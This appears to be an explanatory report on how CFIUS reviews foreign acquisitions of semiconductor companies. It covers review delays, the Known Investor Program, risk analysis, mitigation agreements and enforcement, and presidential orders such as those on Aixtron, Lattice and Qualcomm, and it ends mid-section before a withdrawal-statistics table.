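Government shutdowns add delays that the official figures leave out. When Congress fails to fund the agencies, the legal deadlines stop and restart once funding returns. This happened three times during the handling of notices filed in 2025:

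- October 1 to November 12, 2025, across the government
- January 31 to February 3, 2026, at the Treasury and several other CFIUS agencies
- February 14 to April 30, 2026, at parts of the Department of Homeland Security

The last of these affected only one department, but it stopped the deadlines for every case. If CFIUS had accepted the fund's notice on December 15, 2025, the 90th day would normally have fallen in mid-March. The two pauses in 2026 would have moved it to June 2, though CFIUS would still have recorded the case as taking 90 days.

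CFIUS could not accept new filings normally during the government shutdowns, so some companies had to wait before their review period began. In August 2026 Covington wrote that CFIUS was handling easy cases on time but still had a backlog of complicated ones, partly because experienced staff had left. A purchase agreement with a fixed closing deadline needs to allow for these delays, or the buyer may lose the deal while CFIUS is still within its legal time limit.

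### The Known Investor Program

CFIUS asks frequent investors for much of the same information every time they file. President Trump's investment policy of February 2025 called for a "fast track" for investors from allied and partner countries, and in May 2025 the Treasury announced the Known Investor Program. Under the program, investors would answer a detailed questionnaire about their owners, managers and foreign ties, so that CFIUS would already have this information when they filed.

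The fast-track program was still a pilot in September 2026, and the Treasury expected to introduce it in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). CFIUS chose the pilot's participants from its most frequent filers and keeps their names confidential.

The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) sets out proposed conditions for joining. "Adversary countries" are those named in the February 2025 policy, including China and Russia. Among other things, an investor would have to:

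- have filed at least three separate deals in the past three years, with at least one cleared or ending as a declaration without a conclusion
- expect to file another deal within 12 months
- have received no CFIUS notice of a material misstatement or a material breach of its conditions in the past five years
- have its headquarters and main place of business outside adversary countries
- have no adversary government, or company on certain US restricted lists, holding more than 10 percent or the right to appoint a director
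- have no director or senior officer who is a citizen of an adversary country or mainly works in one
- knowingly use no components or equipment from companies on certain restricted lists

The Chinese fund in the example could not join. The Japanese and Emirati funds might qualify, but only if they often invest in the United States, so the program would not help a foreign company making its first American acquisition. The last two conditions could also exclude many large electronics groups. A Japanese equipment maker would be ineligible if its senior vice president for China worked in Shanghai, or if one of its offices used network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Treasury asked for comments by March 18, 2026, and may still change these conditions.

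The "fast track" would give members only limited help. CFIUS says its jurisdiction and the Section 721 process will not change under the program, so the 30-day and 45-day periods would remain. The Treasury also promises no particular outcome. CSIS points out that the questionnaire covers only the investor, and CFIUS would still have to examine the American company in each deal. For an AI chip designer, that examination could account for most of the time CFIUS needs.

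CSIS reports that some commenters asked the Treasury for lower filing costs or a presumption that members' deals carry less risk. They doubted that the benefits would justify collecting so many documents, especially for investors CFIUS already knows well. Early experience partly supports these doubts. Covington found that pilot participants had to spend considerable time and provide considerable information, and that their reviews had not yet become noticeably more efficient or predictable.

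## How the Committee judges a chip deal and when conditions are enough

CFIUS cannot impose conditions on a deal, suspend it or send it to the President merely because the buyer is foreign and the target makes chips. It must first analyze the risk, using credible evidence, and decide that other laws do not deal with it adequately. CFIUS divides the analysis into three parts:

- threat: whether the buyer has the intent and capability to harm national security
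- vulnerability: how far the nature of the American business leaves national security open to harm
- consequence: the damage that could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited that weakness

A hostile buyer poses little risk if the company makes a chip that anyone can buy from ten suppliers. A company that is the only supplier of a military chip is a serious vulnerability, but the risk may still be small if the buyer has no reason to exploit that.

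"Intent" covers more than hostility. CFIUS staff have published a table, called a risk matrix, that applies the three parts to eight common kinds of risk. It describes a threat to supply as a buyer that intends to restrict supply or may "take actions that could result in" a restriction. A friendly company that plans to close an unprofitable product line could fit that description.

### What the intelligence assessment adds

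The Director of National Intelligence must give CFIUS an assessment of the threat within 30 days of the start of a case. The Department of Defense (DoD) contributes to that assessment and separately studies the vulnerability and the consequences. Under DoD's instruction on CFIUS (2021), 13 defense intelligence bodies must send the Director any relevant information they have about a case or state in writing that they have none.

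The notice contains a great deal about the buyer, but the parties write it. Intelligence agencies may know of a government's influence over the buyer, or of business partners, that the notice leaves out. A notice can also contain false information. The U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement* describes a 2024 case in which a filing contained five material misstatements, including forged documents and signatures. The foreign buyer had misrepresented where the money for the deal came from. CFIUS fined the filing party $1.25 million, the maximum at the time, and the parties abandoned the deal. The Treasury does not say how CFIUS discovered the forgeries.

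DoD's technical offices have until day 21 to report concerns about the American company. The office that coordinates their answers may find a risk in the combined answers even if no single office found one. The coordinating office then describes scenarios in which the buyer could exploit a weakness, and the other CFIUS agencies comment on the analysis. Those agencies must agree that a risk exists before DoD presents a plan to address it.

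DoD counts only the risk that would arise "because, and only because, of the transaction". This matters for chip equipment because a buyer may already be a customer. If a Chinese chip maker can lawfully buy a machine and take it apart, CFIUS should not count what the chip maker could learn that way as a risk of the acquisition. The added risk comes from what only an owner gets, such as design files and engineers.

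### Supply chains and technological leadership

Section 721 lists factors for CFIUS to consider and lets it add others. Several bear directly on chips:

- the domestic production, skilled workers and technology that national defense needs
- foreign control of the industries that provide them
- American technological leadership in areas that affect national security
- the effect on critical technologies
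- whether a foreign government controls the buyer
- whether technology with military uses could be diverted through the buyer's country

Congress last revised this list in 2007. In *Executive Order 14083* (2022), President Joseph Biden told CFIUS how to apply two of the factors and added three more. The order names microelectronics and artificial intelligence among the technologies that matter for both supply chains and technological leadership.

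The order tells CFIUS to consider supply chains even when a company doesn't sell to the military. The Committee should look at whether the company supplies the government or defense contractors indirectly, how many other suppliers exist, including in allied countries, and how much of the supply chain the buyer already owns. A small toolmaker with no Pentagon contract can therefore matter if a fab that serves the Pentagon depends on its machines.

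On leadership, the order directs CFIUS to consider whether a deal could lead to future advances in technology that would undermine national security. In *CFIUS*, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) explains that CFIUS must now consider what the buyer's country would gain as well as what the United States would lose. This matters for know-how, which a buyer can copy without taking it away from the American company. A rival's chip industry could save years of work even if the United States lost no production. CRS notes that China has used acquisitions in the United States to fill gaps in its semiconductor technology.

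The order also covers a buyer's ties to third parties and its earlier purchases. CFIUS can ask the Commerce Department to analyze the industry and the pattern of foreign acquisitions in it. The other two new factors, cybersecurity and Americans' sensitive data, matter less to most chip-equipment makers.

CFIUS still cites Biden's order as guidance, although the order did not extend the Committee's jurisdiction and does not mention China by name. People outside the government can't easily tell whether the order has changed any CFIUS decisions, because they are confidential. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed the order's practical effect as an open question for Congress.

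### Allies and adversaries since 2025

The White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy*, which President Trump signed on February 21, 2025, distinguishes more sharply between countries. It names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro as foreign adversaries. It directs the government to use CFIUS and other legal tools to restrict China-affiliated investment in American technology.

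The policy promises easier access for investors from allied and partner countries, including the fast track for known investors, but nationality alone does not qualify them. In sensitive businesses, restrictions on these investors are to ease "in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence from" the technology-acquisition practices of China and other adversaries. A Gulf fund that invests heavily in Chinese chip companies may therefore face more restrictions than one that has sold those stakes. Passive investments remain welcome from every country.

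The memorandum applies only as far as the law permits and could not amend Section 721, so CFIUS must still analyze each Chinese deal on the evidence. But the President's statement that China systematically directs investment to obtain technology makes it harder in practice for a Chinese buyer to answer the threat part of that analysis.

Trump also promised to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investors from adversary countries. More generally, he wanted agreements to consist of concrete steps that companies could finish within a set time. The Conference Board's *New US Policy Affects Inbound, Outbound Investment* said it was unclear whether this would cause CFIUS to reject more deals.

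CFIUS applied mitigation measures or conditions to 25 notices in 2025, about 12 percent, the same number as in 2024. It does not publish the buyers' countries for these cases, so the unchanged total could reflect fewer agreements with Chinese investors and more with others.

### Leaks, lost supply and sabotage

It helps to separate the ways in which a foreign owner could do harm, as Moran, in *Three Threats*, did for CFIUS analysts. An owner could pass on know-how, cut off supply, or use the company for sabotage or surveillance. Each calls for different evidence:

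| Harm | What CFIUS needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Leak of know-how | What the buyer does not already know, and who else might receive it |
| Denial of supply | Whether customers have other suppliers, and how long a switch would take |
| Sabotage or surveillance | Whether the company's products, software or staff can reach sensitive systems or places |

One deal can raise more than one of these concerns. Mondaq's *White House Orders Divestiture of Digital Chip Business Following CFIUS Investigation* reports that when HieFo bought a chip business from the American company EMCORE, CFIUS worried about HieFo's access to intellectual property and expertise, and about chips being diverted abroad, particularly to people and companies linked to China.

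### One toolmaker and three buyers

Suppose a California company makes deposition tools that coat wafers with films a few atoms thick. Its customers include large fabs that make AI accelerators and a small fab that makes military chips. Two other companies, one American and one Japanese, sell similar tools, but the military fab would need 18 months to test and approve a replacement.

Three buyers each offer to purchase the whole company: the Japanese competitor, a fund owned by a Gulf state, and a fund backed by the Chinese state. The vulnerability is nearly the same in each case because it depends mainly on the company. The threat differs, and so do the consequences, since the buyers would learn different things and have different uses for them. A plausible assessment might look like this:

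| | Japanese competitor | Gulf state fund | Chinese state-backed fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of know-how | Low, since it already makes such tools | Depends on its Chinese partners and holdings | High |
| Denial of supply | Moderate, since it may merge the two product lines | Low, unless it moves production | High in a political crisis |
| Sabotage or surveillance | Low | Low to moderate | High, through software updates and visiting engineers |
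| Likely result | Clearance, perhaps with a promise to continue supply | Clearance with conditions if its ties to China are weak | Abandonment or referral to the President |

The Japanese company is the friendliest buyer, but its offer, unlike the Gulf fund's, would reduce the number of suppliers from three to two and give the new owner a commercial reason to discontinue one of its overlapping tools. Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild raised a similar concern. A promise to keep making the tool the military fab uses until the fab has approved a replacement might be enough.

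The Gulf fund has no tool business that could use the know-how directly, so CFIUS would want to know who else could use it. If the fund owned a large share of a Chinese memory maker, that company would be an obvious recipient, and CFIUS would have to judge whether the fund could keep the two investments separate. Because the fund is state-owned, CFIUS must also conduct a full investigation unless the agencies determine during the review that the deal will not impair national security. If DoD is leading the case with the Treasury, the Deputy Secretary of Defense must sign the certification to Congress before CFIUS can clear the deal.

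The gain to China may decide the Chinese fund's case. The California company could keep its factory open and fill every American order while its methods helped Chinese fabs make machines that US export controls keep them from buying. The fund might offer to leave the engineers alone and never ask for a drawing. But under DoD's instruction, staff are to consider whether a technology gives the United States such an advantage that "no mitigation to prevent technology transfer should even be attempted". An advanced deposition process might qualify, although the instruction doesn't list which technologies do.

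New facts could change any of these results. The Chinese fund might be buying a company whose only product is an old tool that Chinese firms already make well, or intelligence might show that the Japanese competitor has been sharing designs with a Chinese joint venture.

### What mitigation agreements require

When CFIUS finds a risk, it may clear the deal with conditions only if they resolve the risk. By law, the conditions must be reasonably likely to work, and the government must be able to verify and monitor compliance.

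To guard against leaks, the toolmaker could start with separate computer networks and a list of people allowed to see process data. It might also need the security officer's approval before foreign nationals visit, and a written policy on what its staff may tell the owner. Under a stricter arrangement, such as a proxy agreement or voting trust, approved Americans exercise the foreign owner's voting rights. The owner still receives the profits but has little say in running the business.

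Supply conditions are simpler. The company promises to keep making a product for a set period and to warn the government before changing or ending production. To protect against sabotage, CFIUS can require the company to keep its existing production methods, have its source code tested and use only approved vendors. CFIUS can go further in an unusual case, as it did with the agreement giving the government a "golden share" in U.S. Steel.

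Most agreements also put someone inside the company to watch over compliance. A security officer handles the daily work, while a security director sits on the board and checks that business decisions respect the agreement. For GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), auditors read 19 agreements and found how often each requirement appeared:

| Requirement | Agreements out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Staff who meet criteria set by the government | 17 |
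| Government access and inspection | 16 |
| Specific company policies or procedures | 11 |
| An outside auditor or monitor | 8 |

GAO warned that these 19 may not represent the rest. In one of them, the company had 14 days to nominate a security officer who lived in the United States, held only US citizenship and was eligible for a Secret-level clearance. Government agencies interview and approve such candidates. The agencies can also reject a proposed auditor or monitor, although the company pays for that person's work.

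CFIUS cleared only 15 of the 25 notices counted for 2025 under mitigation agreements, so the total overstates how often it let a deal go ahead with conditions. In seven others, the parties were abandoning the deal, and the conditions either limited the risk until the buyer had left or addressed concerns that remained afterward. CFIUS also uses interim measures to prevent harm during a review, as it did with Magnachip.

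### Who checks, and how often

The Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each new agreement. They read the company's reports, question its security officer and visit its sites, where they interview staff and inspect records, computer systems and locked areas. They sometimes bring their own engineers or scientists. DoD officials told GAO they had taken several technical experts on one visit involving the semiconductor industry.

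These agreements accumulate because most have no end date. CFIUS had about five in force at the end of 2000 and almost 230 at the end of 2022. Agencies are supposed to end those that are no longer needed, and DoD reassesses the risk at least every five years. But officials told GAO that requests to end an agreement typically took many months. CFIUS terminated 23 in 2025 and finished the year with 234. Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* gives 242 for the year before.

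Staffing has not kept up with the work of monitoring agreements. When GAO did its audit, each DoD case officer was responsible for about 27 agreements, against a goal of 15. Treasury officials thought visits should generally happen at least once a year, but they were visiting many companies only about once every three years. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead the monitoring of agreements in its own field because it lacked the staff.

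The Treasury planned to double its monitoring staff by the fall of 2024. Fenwick's *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Oversight and Monitoring Remain Active Despite Decrease* reports 43 visits to companies in 2023, 79 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. With 234 agreements to monitor, the 2025 rate averages about one visit per company every six years, although some agreements need several visits a year and others need none. CFIUS does not explain the fall in visits, but it reported staff shortages and a long government shutdown in 2025.

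### Which breaches have led to fines

CFIUS fined only two parties before 2023. Since then it has fined six more for breaking conditions, according to the Treasury's published list:

| Year | Breach | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Repeated failures to set up security policies and report adequately | $1 million |
| 2019 | Failure to restrict and monitor access to protected data | $750,000 |
| 2023 | Buyer missed its deadline to sell its stake | $200,000 |
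| 2023 | Buyer missed its deadline to sell its stake, in a separate case | $100,000 |
| 2023 | Company twice failed to keep a notice of foreign ownership on its website | $990,000 |
| 2024 | Majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, leaving no security director | $8.5 million |
| 2024 | Parties failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary | $18 million |
| 2024 | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly | $60 million |

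T-Mobile is the only company the Treasury names on the list, and none of the descriptions mentions chips. CFIUS concluded that T-Mobile's violations had harmed national security. According to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024), the company said that technical problems had affected a few law enforcement requests for information, that it had reported the issue, and that no data breach had occurred.

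Many breaches do not lead to a fine. CFIUS may instead send a letter recording the violation, usually for a first, accidental and limited breach that did no harm. The Treasury's examples of breaches that drew a letter include a failure to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property, the kind that would matter most at a chip-equipment maker. CFIUS can also agree on a plan to fix the breach, seek a court order, or reopen a deal it has cleared.

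All member agencies must agree before CFIUS imposes a fine. GAO found in 2024 that the agencies had no written process for reaching that agreement, which delayed some cases. Treasury accepted GAO's recommendation to write one. T-Mobile's violations ended in June 2021, and CFIUS resolved the case three years later.

### Can conditions keep know-how from leaking?

Conditions are most likely to succeed when the buyer can profit without learning how the product works. The Gulf fund could own the toolmaker for years and collect its dividends without ever needing a process recipe, so it would lose little by accepting a ban on technical access and could lose a great deal by breaching it. In the $18 million case, for example, the foreign buyer also agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary that held the sensitive assets. Treasury officials told GAO that most violations were minor and typically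 happened while companies were still setting up their new procedures.

An owner that bought the company for its technology is harder to restrict. An equipment maker that buys another company normally wants its engineers to work with their new colleagues, compare test results and solve problems together. A strict barrier between the two groups removes much of the reason for the purchase, so managers on both sides have a lasting incentive to work around it.

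Inspectors also find it harder to monitor know-how than supply. DoD officials said that checking a supply agreement may involve little more than confirming that the company still makes the product. But an engineer can explain the right gas mixture in a short conversation that leaves no record. A fine may discourage further leaks, but the owner keeps the knowledge it has already gained.

The published breaches give the skeptics some support. In one case, the parties had not transferred the sensitive assets when the deal closed, so the assets were never behind the barrier. In another, the shareholders removed the directors who were supposed to restrain them. CFIUS caught both breaches, but no one can know how many leaks it missed. The official view that most violations are minor is based on those that agencies found or companies reported, and the Treasury told GAO that it had trouble counting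 even those.

No public study has measured how often know-how leaks under these agreements. GAO examined staffing and procedures instead. The available evidence suggests that conditions protect reasonably well against carelessness and ordinary commercial temptation. They protect poorly against a buyer whose government wants the technology, because that buyer may be willing to pay a fine a few years later to get it. CFIUS should therefore be much less willing to rely on conditions for the Chinese fund than for the other two buyers, even if all three sign identical terms.

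Trump prefers steps that companies can finish within a set time, which require less monitoring. The toolmaker could sell its most sensitive product line to an American company before the Gulf fund takes over, and CFIUS could verify the sale once. But if the fund kept that product line, restrictions on access to it would have to last as long as the know-how remained valuable.

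## Blocking a deal: the presidential orders since 2012

Under Section 721, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2023), the President can suspend or prohibit a covered transaction only if he makes two findings. He must find "credible evidence" that leads him to believe the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". He must also judge that other laws do not give him "adequate and appropriate authority" to deal with the threat.

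Neither finding is hard to make. Because the buyer only has to be someone who "might" threaten national security, the President does not have to show that the buyer plans harm or that harm is likely. The other finding, that other laws are inadequate, rests on his own judgment. A buyer could argue that export controls already keep an American chip company's designs from leaving the country, but the President only has to conclude that they are not enough. He also does not have to explain why he chose Section 721 over the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the emergency law that seemed too drastic to use against Fujitsu in 1987, because the statute excludes that law from the comparison.

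The President must weigh, "as appropriate", the same factors as CFIUS. The law does not require him to publish his evidence, and the findings in his orders mostly repeat the words of the statute. The Treasury has usually given the reasons in a short separate statement.

The president has 15 days to decide whether to block a deal, starting when the CFIUS investigation ends or when the deal is referred to him, whichever comes first. He must announce his decision even if he lets the deal proceed. If he prohibits it, he can direct the Attorney General to seek a court order enforcing the decision, including a forced sale.

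Few cases reach the president, because most parties withdraw once CFIUS tells them it will recommend a prohibition. The orders are therefore an unusual sample, involving parties who insisted on a decision or buyers who already owned the business.

### The ten orders

| Date of order | Buyer | Target and its business | Value | Already closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 28, 2012 | Ralls, owned by two Chinese nationals | Four wind farm companies in Oregon | About $6 million | Yes |
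| December 2, 2016 | Grand Chip, owned by Chinese investors | US business of Aixtron, chip equipment | €670 million for all of Aixtron | No |
| September 13, 2017 | Canyon Bridge, a fund with Chinese state money | Lattice, programmable chips | $1.3 billion | No |
| March 12, 2018 | Broadcom, Singapore | Qualcomm, mobile phone chips | $117 billion | No |
| March 6, 2020 | Beijing Shiji, China | StayNTouch, hotel software | — | Yes |
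| August 14, 2020 | ByteDance, China | Musical.ly, a video app later merged into TikTok | Up to $1 billion | Yes |
| May 13, 2024 | MineOne, mostly Chinese-owned | Land near a Wyoming missile base, used for cryptocurrency mining | — | Yes |
| January 3, 2025 | Nippon Steel, Japan | U.S. Steel | $14.9 billion | No |
| July 8, 2025 | Suirui, China | Jupiter Systems, video display equipment | — | Yes |
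| January 2, 2026 | HieFo, controlled by a Chinese citizen | EMCORE's digital chip business | $2.9 million | Yes |

A dash marks a deal without a well-documented price. The HieFo order was the most recent when the Congressional Research Service updated its list on April 28, 2026. The government never enforced the orders against ByteDance and Nippon Steel, and President Trump later reversed the one against Nippon Steel.

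Neither the price nor the age of a deal reliably predicts whether a President will block it. HieFo paid less than $3 million, but its purchase included a semiconductor factory as well as chip designs, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*. Suirui had owned Jupiter for more than five years when the President ordered the deal unwound, according to Debevoise's *President Trump Uses CFIUS to Unwind 2020 Chinese Acquisition of Jupiter Systems* (2025).

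Eight of the ten buyers had Chinese owners or backers. Six of the ten had already completed their purchases, so presidents ordered them to sell. Three of the four deals stopped before closing involved chips. Stopping a deal early matters more when the main worry is know-how, because a buyer keeps it even after a forced sale.

The official statistics do not match this list year by year because CFIUS assigns each presidential decision to the year in which the review began. CFIUS reports nine decisions for 2016 to 2025, although Presidents issued only eight orders in those years. The January 2026 order against HieFo appears to count toward 2025. CFIUS also shows a decision for 2019, when no President issued an order, and two for 2024. Hogan Lovells' *Recent CFIUS developments* explains that one of the 2024 decisions is the Nippon Steel order, which President Biden signed in January 2025.

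### Aixtron, a German company with a California subsidiary

Aixtron, of Herzogenrath in western Germany, makes deposition machines, in which gases containing metals react on a heated wafer and leave a thin crystal layer. Manufacturers use them to make chips from compounds such as gallium nitride instead of silicon. Most of the products are civilian, including LEDs and lasers, but the technology also has uses in radar and satellite communications. Bloomberg's *Obama Impedes Chinese Takeover of Aixtron on Security Risk* (2016) identified the American defense contractor Northrop Grumman as an Aixtron customer.

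In May 2016 Aixtron agreed to a takeover by Grand Chip Investment, a German company that a Chinese fund had set up for the purpose. The offer was €6 a share, about 51 percent above the average price over the previous three months. According to Semiconductor Today's *China's Grand Chip abandons acquisition of Aixtron* (2016), the Chinese businessman Zhendong Liu held 51 percent of the fund, and an investment company controlled by two other private investors held the rest.

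The Treasury saw more government involvement than this ownership suggested, saying that some of the ultimate investors had Chinese government ownership. Part of the money was to come from Sino IC Leasing, which belonged to a fund the Chinese government had set up to build its chip industry. A month before the order, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker had given a speech about China's plan to spend $150 billion on producing more of its own chips.

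Aixtron told investors that Grand Chip had promised to keep the company's headquarters in Herzogenrath, leave the patents with the company, and continue research at its centers in Germany, Britain and California. These promises could reassure employees and the German government about jobs, but they did little to keep Aixtron's know-how from the new owner.

Germany approved the takeover on September 8, then withdrew its approval on October 21 and reopened its review. The economy ministry said the deal could reveal security-related know-how, particularly for the defense sector. Deputy minister Matthias Machnig told a newspaper that the government had received previously unknown security information. Covington's *President Obama Blocks Chinese Acquisition of Aixtron SE* (2016) cites press reports that US intelligence officials had raised concerns with their German counterparts. If so, the United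 States was influencing the outcome through Germany's review before finishing its own.

The CFIUS investigation ended on November 17. CFIUS told the companies that neither their proposals nor any other conditions it had considered would resolve its concerns, and that it would refer the case to the President unless they abandoned the deal. Grand Chip Investment (2016) announced that the companies had refused and would keep looking for a solution. President Obama prohibited the acquisition of Aixtron's US business on December 2, the last day allowed. No President had previously used Section 721 to stop a deal before it closed.

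The Treasury said the risk came partly from the military applications of Aixtron's "overall technical body of knowledge and experience", and from the US business's contribution to that knowledge. According to Covington, this was the first time CFIUS had said publicly that the know-how of a company's people could be a national security concern. Orrick's *Six Crucial Points About the Prohibition on Chinese Investors' Acquisition of U.S* (2016) concluded that the government was probably worried about chips made from gallium nitride or similar compounds.

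Obama's legal authority covered only part of Aixtron, which had 136 of its 713 employees in the United States and made about a fifth of its sales there. The order, printed in the Federal Register, defined the US business as the California subsidiary, its shares and any Aixtron asset used for the subsidiary's American business, including US patents. Covington thought this wording might cover assets outside the United States and expected any lawsuit to focus on whether the wording exceeded CFIUS's authority.

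Aixtron responded that the order did not stop Grand Chip from buying its shares. In theory, Aixtron could have first sold the California business, about one-fifth of the company, and Grand Chip could have bought the rest. But the offer depended on clearance from CFIUS or the President, and Germany had not restored its own approval. The offer for the whole company lapsed within a week. Fortune's *China Is Angry With the Obama Administration for Blocking This Merger* (2016) reported that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of using national security to depart from market principles.

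Aixtron warned that it might need to cut jobs, but it recovered as an independent company. In 2017 it sold its California-based memory-chip equipment business to Eugene Technology of South Korea, after CFIUS approved the sale. Demand for machines to make power chips later helped Aixtron's annual revenue grow from €197 million in 2016 to €630 million in 2023. The order kept a Chinese fund from owning the company but did not stop Chinese manufacturers from buying its machines, and they remained important customers.

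### Lattice and the source of its buyer's money

Lattice Semiconductor, based in Oregon, designs chips that customers can program after manufacture, whereas an ordinary chip's circuits have a fixed function when they leave the fab. This makes Lattice's chips useful in products that sell in small numbers or need later changes, from industrial machines to communications equipment. Lattice owned no fabs, so a buyer would mainly have acquired its designs, its engineers and the software that customers use to program the chips.

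On November 3, 2016, Lattice agreed to sell itself to Canyon Bridge Capital Partners for $8.30 a share, or $1.3 billion including debt. Canyon Bridge was a new private equity firm in Palo Alto, California. Later that month, Reuters traced some of the firm's money to China's central government. More than 20 members of the House of Representatives then asked the Treasury to stop the deal, arguing that it could disrupt the military's supply chain.

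The companies filed with CFIUS three times while they tried to negotiate conditions. In September 2017, CFIUS was still unwilling to clear the deal, so they took their case to President Trump. Lattice's chief executive, Darin Billerbeck, called their offer the most comprehensive set of protections anyone had proposed for a foreign purchase in the semiconductor industry and said the deal would double the number of American jobs at Lattice.

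Trump prohibited the purchase on September 13, 2017, in his first order under Section 721. The Treasury gave four reasons:

- the buyer might obtain Lattice's intellectual property
- the Chinese government was supporting the deal
- the US government needed a trustworthy supply of semiconductors
- the US government used Lattice products

The last reason could be true even if, as Lattice stated, it did not sell chips to the US military. Civilian agencies might have used the chips, or Lattice might have sold them to distributors and equipment makers whose products ended up in government systems. The Treasury did not say which products it meant, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government depended on Lattice or whether the company's larger rivals could have replaced it.

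The ownership argument was stronger. Canyon Bridge had an American address and American managers, but the order also named its backer, China Venture Capital Fund Corporation, which was owned by Chinese state-owned entities. As with Aixtron, the government concluded that no conditions would be sufficient.

After the order, Lattice and Canyon Bridge ended their merger. The fund then bought Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics processors, for £550 million, and the British government did not object at the time. Imagination sold MIPS, its California processor business, to a different buyer, so the takeover no longer included the part of the company most likely to bring it before CFIUS.

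Lattice stayed independent, and at the end of 2021 its shares traded above $70, more than eight times Canyon Bridge's offer. When its shareholders lost that bid in 2017, it was 30 percent above the market price, and they could not have known the shares would rise so much.

### Broadcom's hostile bid for Qualcomm

Qualcomm, based in San Diego, designs chips that connect phones to mobile networks and earns large fees from patents on that technology. In November 2017 Broadcom, a chip company legally based in Singapore, offered $70 a share for it. Qualcomm's board rejected the offer as too low. Broadcom then asked Qualcomm's shareholders to replace most of the directors with its own candidates, who would presumably agree to a sale. By late February 2018 Broadcom's offer was $79 a share, or about $117 billion.

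On January 29, Qualcomm's managers sought CFIUS's help by filing a notice without Broadcom. On March 4, two days before the shareholder vote, CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to postpone it for 30 days. Broadcom called Qualcomm's secret filing a desperate act. CFIUS had intervened in a contested election for control of a public company before any merger agreement existed.

The next day, Aimen Mir, a Treasury official, set out the government's concerns in unusual detail in a letter to the companies' lawyers. He wrote that Broadcom would probably take a "private equity"-style approach, cutting long-term investment to raise short-term profits. Broadcom had arranged $106 billion in loans for the purchase, and the debt would add to the pressure to cut costs. Mir expected Qualcomm's research to suffer.

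The letter connected this to China through 5G, the generation of mobile networks then about to launch. Companies agree on technical standards so that phones and networks from different makers can work together. A company that invents good methods early can get them into the standard, collect patent fees and influence how later networks develop. Qualcomm was a leader in this work. Mir argued that if it fell behind, Chinese companies, especially Huawei, would fill the gap, and that their dominance of 5G would harm US security. The letter also mentioned the government's reliance on Qualcomm products and Broadcom's relationships with foreign third parties, but did not publicly describe those relationships.

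Broadcom answered each part of this case. It promised to keep up Qualcomm's 5G research, create a $1.5 billion fund to train American engineers, and sell no critical national security assets to foreign companies. It also pointed out that it would soon be an American company. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, had announced at the White House in November, with Trump beside him, that Broadcom would move its legal home to the United States, and the company now moved up the shareholder vote needed to complete the change.

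Broadcom's planned move to the United States gave CFIUS a reason to act quickly, because an American Broadcom might no longer be a foreign person. CFIUS said Broadcom had broken the March 4 order by taking steps toward the move without giving the required notice. On March 12 Trump prohibited the takeover and barred Broadcom's candidates from standing for Qualcomm's board. Broadcom withdrew its bid two days later.

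Qualcomm had a difficult year after the order. In July 2018 it gave up its own $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chip company NXP, because China's competition authority had not approved it, and paid a $2 billion termination fee. Its shares fell below $50 in early 2019, then rose past Broadcom's $79 offer that spring after Qualcomm settled a patent dispute with Apple. As an independent company, Qualcomm increased its research spending from $5.6 billion in fiscal 2018 to $8.8 billion in fiscal 2023, but nobody can say how much Broadcom would have spent.

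### How Qualcomm stretched the idea of national security

In all three chip cases, the companies kept pursuing their deals after CFIUS objected, and their promises about the future did not persuade the government. Officials feared that China would advance in semiconductors or communications. The targets remained independent, and most of the evidence behind the orders stayed secret.

The investors seeking to buy Aixtron and Lattice had links to the Chinese government, and owning those companies could have given them access to know-how. The public case against Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm was that Broadcom would manage Qualcomm badly, or at least too frugally, and that Huawei would benefit. This case did not depend on Broadcom passing secrets to China.

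This argument fits within Section 721. Cutting research is something a foreign buyer might do, and the law lists American technological leadership among the factors to consider. 5G was also a reasonable security concern, since government communications and critical infrastructure would depend on the new networks. Regaining a lost lead in technical standards could take many years.

But an American company with the same business plan and debts could have made the same cuts after taking over Qualcomm, and CFIUS would have had no power to review that deal. Qualcomm's existing managers could also have cut research to please shareholders. The link between Broadcom's nationality and the predicted harm was therefore weak, unless the undisclosed evidence about its foreign relationships was much stronger than the public case.

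The reasoning in the Qualcomm case is also hard to limit. Many takeovers rely on debt and cost-cutting, and many chip companies lead in technology that matters to the military. If CFIUS can object to a bid because research might decline, it could object to a large share of foreign bids for leading American chip companies, including bids from allied countries. That comes close to the economic tests that Congress removed from Exon's bill in 1988. In 2022, President Biden ordered CFIUS to give more attention to technological leadership, which makes the Qualcomm reasoning easier to use again.

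Broadcom completed its move to the United States on April 4, 2018, three weeks after dropping its bid for Qualcomm. That July it agreed to buy CA Technologies, a software company, for $18.9 billion. Broadcom said CFIUS had no role in that deal because both companies were American.

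## Chip deals cleared or abandoned without a presidential order

CFIUS stops more deals than the President does, because most parties abandon their deal once CFIUS tells them it will refer it to him. They ask to withdraw their notice, CFIUS agrees, and the case ends without a presidential order or any published reasons.

In April 2026, the Chinese LED chip maker Sanan Optoelectronics and its Malaysian partner Inari Amertron abandoned a $239 million deal to buy Lumileds, a Dutch LED company with research and factories in the United States. Tang's *Chinese Chipmaker Sanan Drops USD239 Million Plan to Buy Dutch Tech Firm* reports that several rounds of talks with CFIUS failed to resolve its concerns. The Star's *Inari terminates Lumileds acquisition after US blocks deal on security concerns* (2026) reports that CFIUS asked the companies to withdraw their filing and abandon the purchase. They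 applied to withdraw on April 17, and no presidential order followed.

### How often parties withdraw

Most withdrawals are only pauses. These figures come from CFIUS and from Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026):

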